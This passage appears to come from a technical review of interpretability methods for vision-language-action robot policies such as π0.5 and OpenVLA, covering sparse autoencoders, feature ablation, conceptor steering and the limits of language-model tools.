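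### Sparse autoencoders

With probes, and with searches for words such as "slow", researchers have to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) proposes features without labels. It encodes a state h as a longer vector z and then rebuilds the state from it:

z = TopK(Wₑh + bₑ)

ĥ = W_d z + b_d

In the largest autoencoders that Grant and colleagues trained, z has eight times as many entries as h. TopK keeps the 64 largest entries and sets the rest to zero, and training makes ĥ as close to h as possible. A network may store more properties than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, and researchers hope that the larger dictionary separates these properties.

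Researchers can replace h with ĥ during a rollout to check whether an autoencoder has kept the information the robot needs. Grant and colleagues did this with autoencoders that process each position separately and with others that process the average of all positions.

| Model | Unmodified | Each position separately | Average of positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 89.9% | 81.3% | 3.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4% | 80.1% | 7.3% |
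| X-VLA | 95.2% | 50.6% | 80.4% |
| SmolVLA | 67.3% | 67.2% | 66.4% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 83.9% | 80.0% | 82.6% |

π0.5 failed almost completely with the averaged version, even though the reconstruction explained over 95% of the variance. The score is misleading because that autoencoder has only to rebuild the average. Suppose two positions hold 3 and −3. Their average is 0, which the autoencoder can rebuild perfectly, but both positions then receive 0. In π0.5's action expert, the 50 positions stand for the 50 actions in a chunk, so averaging erases the differences between the start of a movement and its end.

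The results for the other models are harder to interpret. SmolVLA may have appeared unaffected because its test was weaker, since the researchers edited only part of each layer's output, as in their activation swaps. Results also depended on how the edit was written back. When the researchers added a correction to the original activations instead of replacing them, success with averaging rose from 0% to 73.3% in one test of OpenVLA-OFT, from 2.0% to 82.0% in GR00T N1.5 and from 3.3% to 100% in X-VLA. The 2.0% and 3.3% figures are hard to reconcile with the table, where both models exceed 80% under replacement. The researchers did not try the correction method with averaging on π0.5.

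An autoencoder can fail this test even without averaging. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) trained one that explained 99.9% of the variance at layer 16 of OpenVLA, but every rollout failed when they inserted its output. At the last layer, 34.8% of rollouts succeeded, compared with 68.0% for the unmodified model. They attribute these failures to OpenVLA's action bins, because a small error can select the wrong bin and errors accumulate until the arm stalls. π0.5, which outputs continuous movements, kept at least 95% success at every layer they tested.

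Explained variance can also be high because a few entries dominate it. If one entry of a state is always 100 or −100 and another is 1 or −1, an autoencoder that ignores the smaller entry still explains 99.99% of the variance, even if that entry determines whether the gripper closes.

### Removing one feature at a time

Grant and colleagues looked for features linked to 79 concepts, such as "open" or "bowl", by comparing tasks that involve a concept with tasks that do not. They then set one feature to zero during rollouts, for about 15,000 combinations of concept and task. Zeroing the feature had no effect in 28% of combinations in SmolVLA, 54% in π0.5, 59% in GR00T N1.5, 82% in X-VLA and 92% in OpenVLA-OFT.

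They interpret this as redundancy. If two features both encode that the target is a bowl and the policy needs only one of them, removing either one alone will show no effect, just as single ablations can miss interchangeable sensors.

The redundancy may also come from the autoencoder, which can split a single property in the model's representation into several features. Some removals probably had no effect because the task did not require the concept or the feature was mislabeled. A null result therefore does not show that the model lacks a feature for "bowl", or that it does not use the one the researchers found.

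Steering with a group of features can work where steering with a single feature may not. In Grant and colleagues' filler-word test, adding a direction built from 32 backbone features raised π0.5's successes from 12 to 64 out of 150, while adding the full direction at the same layer gave 74. The goal can therefore largely be recovered from a small part of the dictionary, but the test does not show how much each of the 32 features contributed.

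Other features have very large effects. At most layers of π0.5's action expert and of GR00T N1.5's action module, at least 40% of removals lowered success by 50 points or more. Such a feature is necessary for the task, but that doesn't show what it does. To credit a feature with a specific ability, such as recognising bowls, researchers have to show that removing it harms that ability more than others.

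### Features tied to events

Jin and colleagues choose features by what happens in a rollout. Their software marks moments when the gripper's path changes and groups those with similar camera images, robot states and elapsed times. It then searches for features that spike or switch on or off at those moments, for example when the gripper closes on a spoon. Since the choice of moments does not depend on the autoencoder, they are less likely to invent a meaning for a feature after seeing when it fires.

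They removed the highest-ranked features one at a time and averaged the results. For comparison, they did the same with the features most active over the whole task and with randomly chosen features.

| Part of the model | Unmodified | Event features | Most active features | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| π0.5 backbone, layer 11 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 94.0% | 95.8% |
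| π0.5 action expert, layer 5 | 96.4% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 73.0% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 17 | 96.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% | 89.3% |

In OpenVLA, a feature's timing was a better guide to its importance than its overall activity, but in π0.5 timing added nothing. Removing a single feature from the backbone had little effect, while removing almost any highly ranked feature from the expert stopped the robot. The expert's dictionary may partly explain this. At layer 5, only about 150 of its 1,024 features ever fire, and about 64 fire at once, so a single feature may carry a large and nearly constant part of the state.

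Even the OpenVLA result does not isolate particular skills. Changing the features that Jin and colleagues had selected for one task lowered success on other tasks by nearly as much, which suggests that these features contribute to movements common to many tasks. The researchers also scaled features in π0.5 while it controlled a real arm that had to approach red or yellow chips. Suppressing features at layer 17 moved the gripper further from the chips named in the instruction but did not reliably control which colour it approached.

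The timing of the edit also matters. When Grant and colleagues removed features from GR00T N1.5 only in the early part of a rollout, success fell by 29.7 points, almost as much as when they removed them throughout (30.5). Removing them only in the middle or at the end lowered success by about 14 points.

### Steering towards successful runs

If many features share an ability, a whole subspace may be a better target than one direction. Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, collect a few successful and failed rollouts of a task and compute a matrix called a conceptor from each group. In the standard definition, a conceptor multiplies each principal direction of the data by

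λ / (λ + a⁻²)

where λ is the variance along that direction and a is a setting. With a = 1, a direction with variance 9 keeps 90% of its size and one with variance 0.1 keeps about 9%. COAST combines the two conceptors into a filter that favours directions typical of success over those typical of failure, and applies it while the robot acts.

Average success rose by about 20 percentage points in simulation and 40 on real robots. Miao and colleagues found that information related to success occupied a few directions rather than one, which fits the evidence of redundancy. Failures looked similar across tasks, but successes were mostly specific to each task.

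They conclude that current VLAs have the knowledge they need but fail to retrieve it when generating actions. The gains show that the existing weights can produce successful behaviour more often. But the filter contains information from successful attempts at the same task, so it may guide the robot towards a typical successful movement without retrieving any general knowledge. Some filters also worked on new tasks with similar failures, which suggests that they do more than reproduce one movement.

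Features can also guide further training. In *Mechanistic Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Models via Few-Shot Demonstrations*, Mitra, Luo and colleagues (2025) introduced Robotic Steering, which fine-tunes only the attention heads that seem relevant to a new task. It selects them by examining each head's output at the last token position. In tests on real robots, they trained π0 and π0.5 on 20 demonstrations. Success after fine-tuning shows that the selected heads can learn the task, but it doesn't show that they were responsible for similar behaviour before. Fine-tuning the same number of random heads for comparison would show how much the selection contributes.

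### Where tools for language models break down

Most of these methods come from research on language models and depend on properties that VLAs may lack. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) identifies seven such properties and sorts VLAs into seven types, each lacking between two and six of them. This is dangerous because a tool can still produce plausible numbers when its assumptions don't hold.

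One of the properties is a single residual stream, but π0.5 has two, one in its backbone and one in its action expert. Jin and colleagues' removals were nearly harmless in one stream and disastrous in the other, so a claim about "the feature for grasping in π0.5" is incomplete unless it specifies the stream.

Language models also have one output matrix, which lets Häon and colleagues read value vectors as words. An expert that outputs continuous movements has no vocabulary, so this method can label neurons in the backbone but not in the expert.

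The layers of a language model are largely alike, so researchers can apply the same edit to each and compare the effects. SmolVLA's expert alternates between two kinds of layer, and its software bypasses the point where researchers usually intervene, so Grant and colleagues used a weaker edit on the expert.

A language model produces each token in one forward pass, whereas π0.5's action expert refines the same action chunk over 10 denoising steps. A feature could matter during the steps that determine the side of the table and hardly at all during those that adjust the final path. Averaging over the steps would hide this difference. Editing a feature at every step could also have a much larger effect than editing it at one.

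Finally, it is harder to check a robot's movements than to check whether a language model outputs "Paris", because a robot can pick up a spoon in many acceptable ways. Rollouts provide a check, but success or failure is a coarse measure, so Jin and colleagues also recorded how high π0.5 lifted a bowl. Amplifying one expert feature by half raised the lift by 6.1 centimetres on one task, and amplifying another raised it by 7.2 centimetres on a second task. The robot succeeded in all 50 of these rollouts, so the success rate alone would not have shown that the features had changed its movement. The ranking had also missed one of the two features, which came from the random sample.
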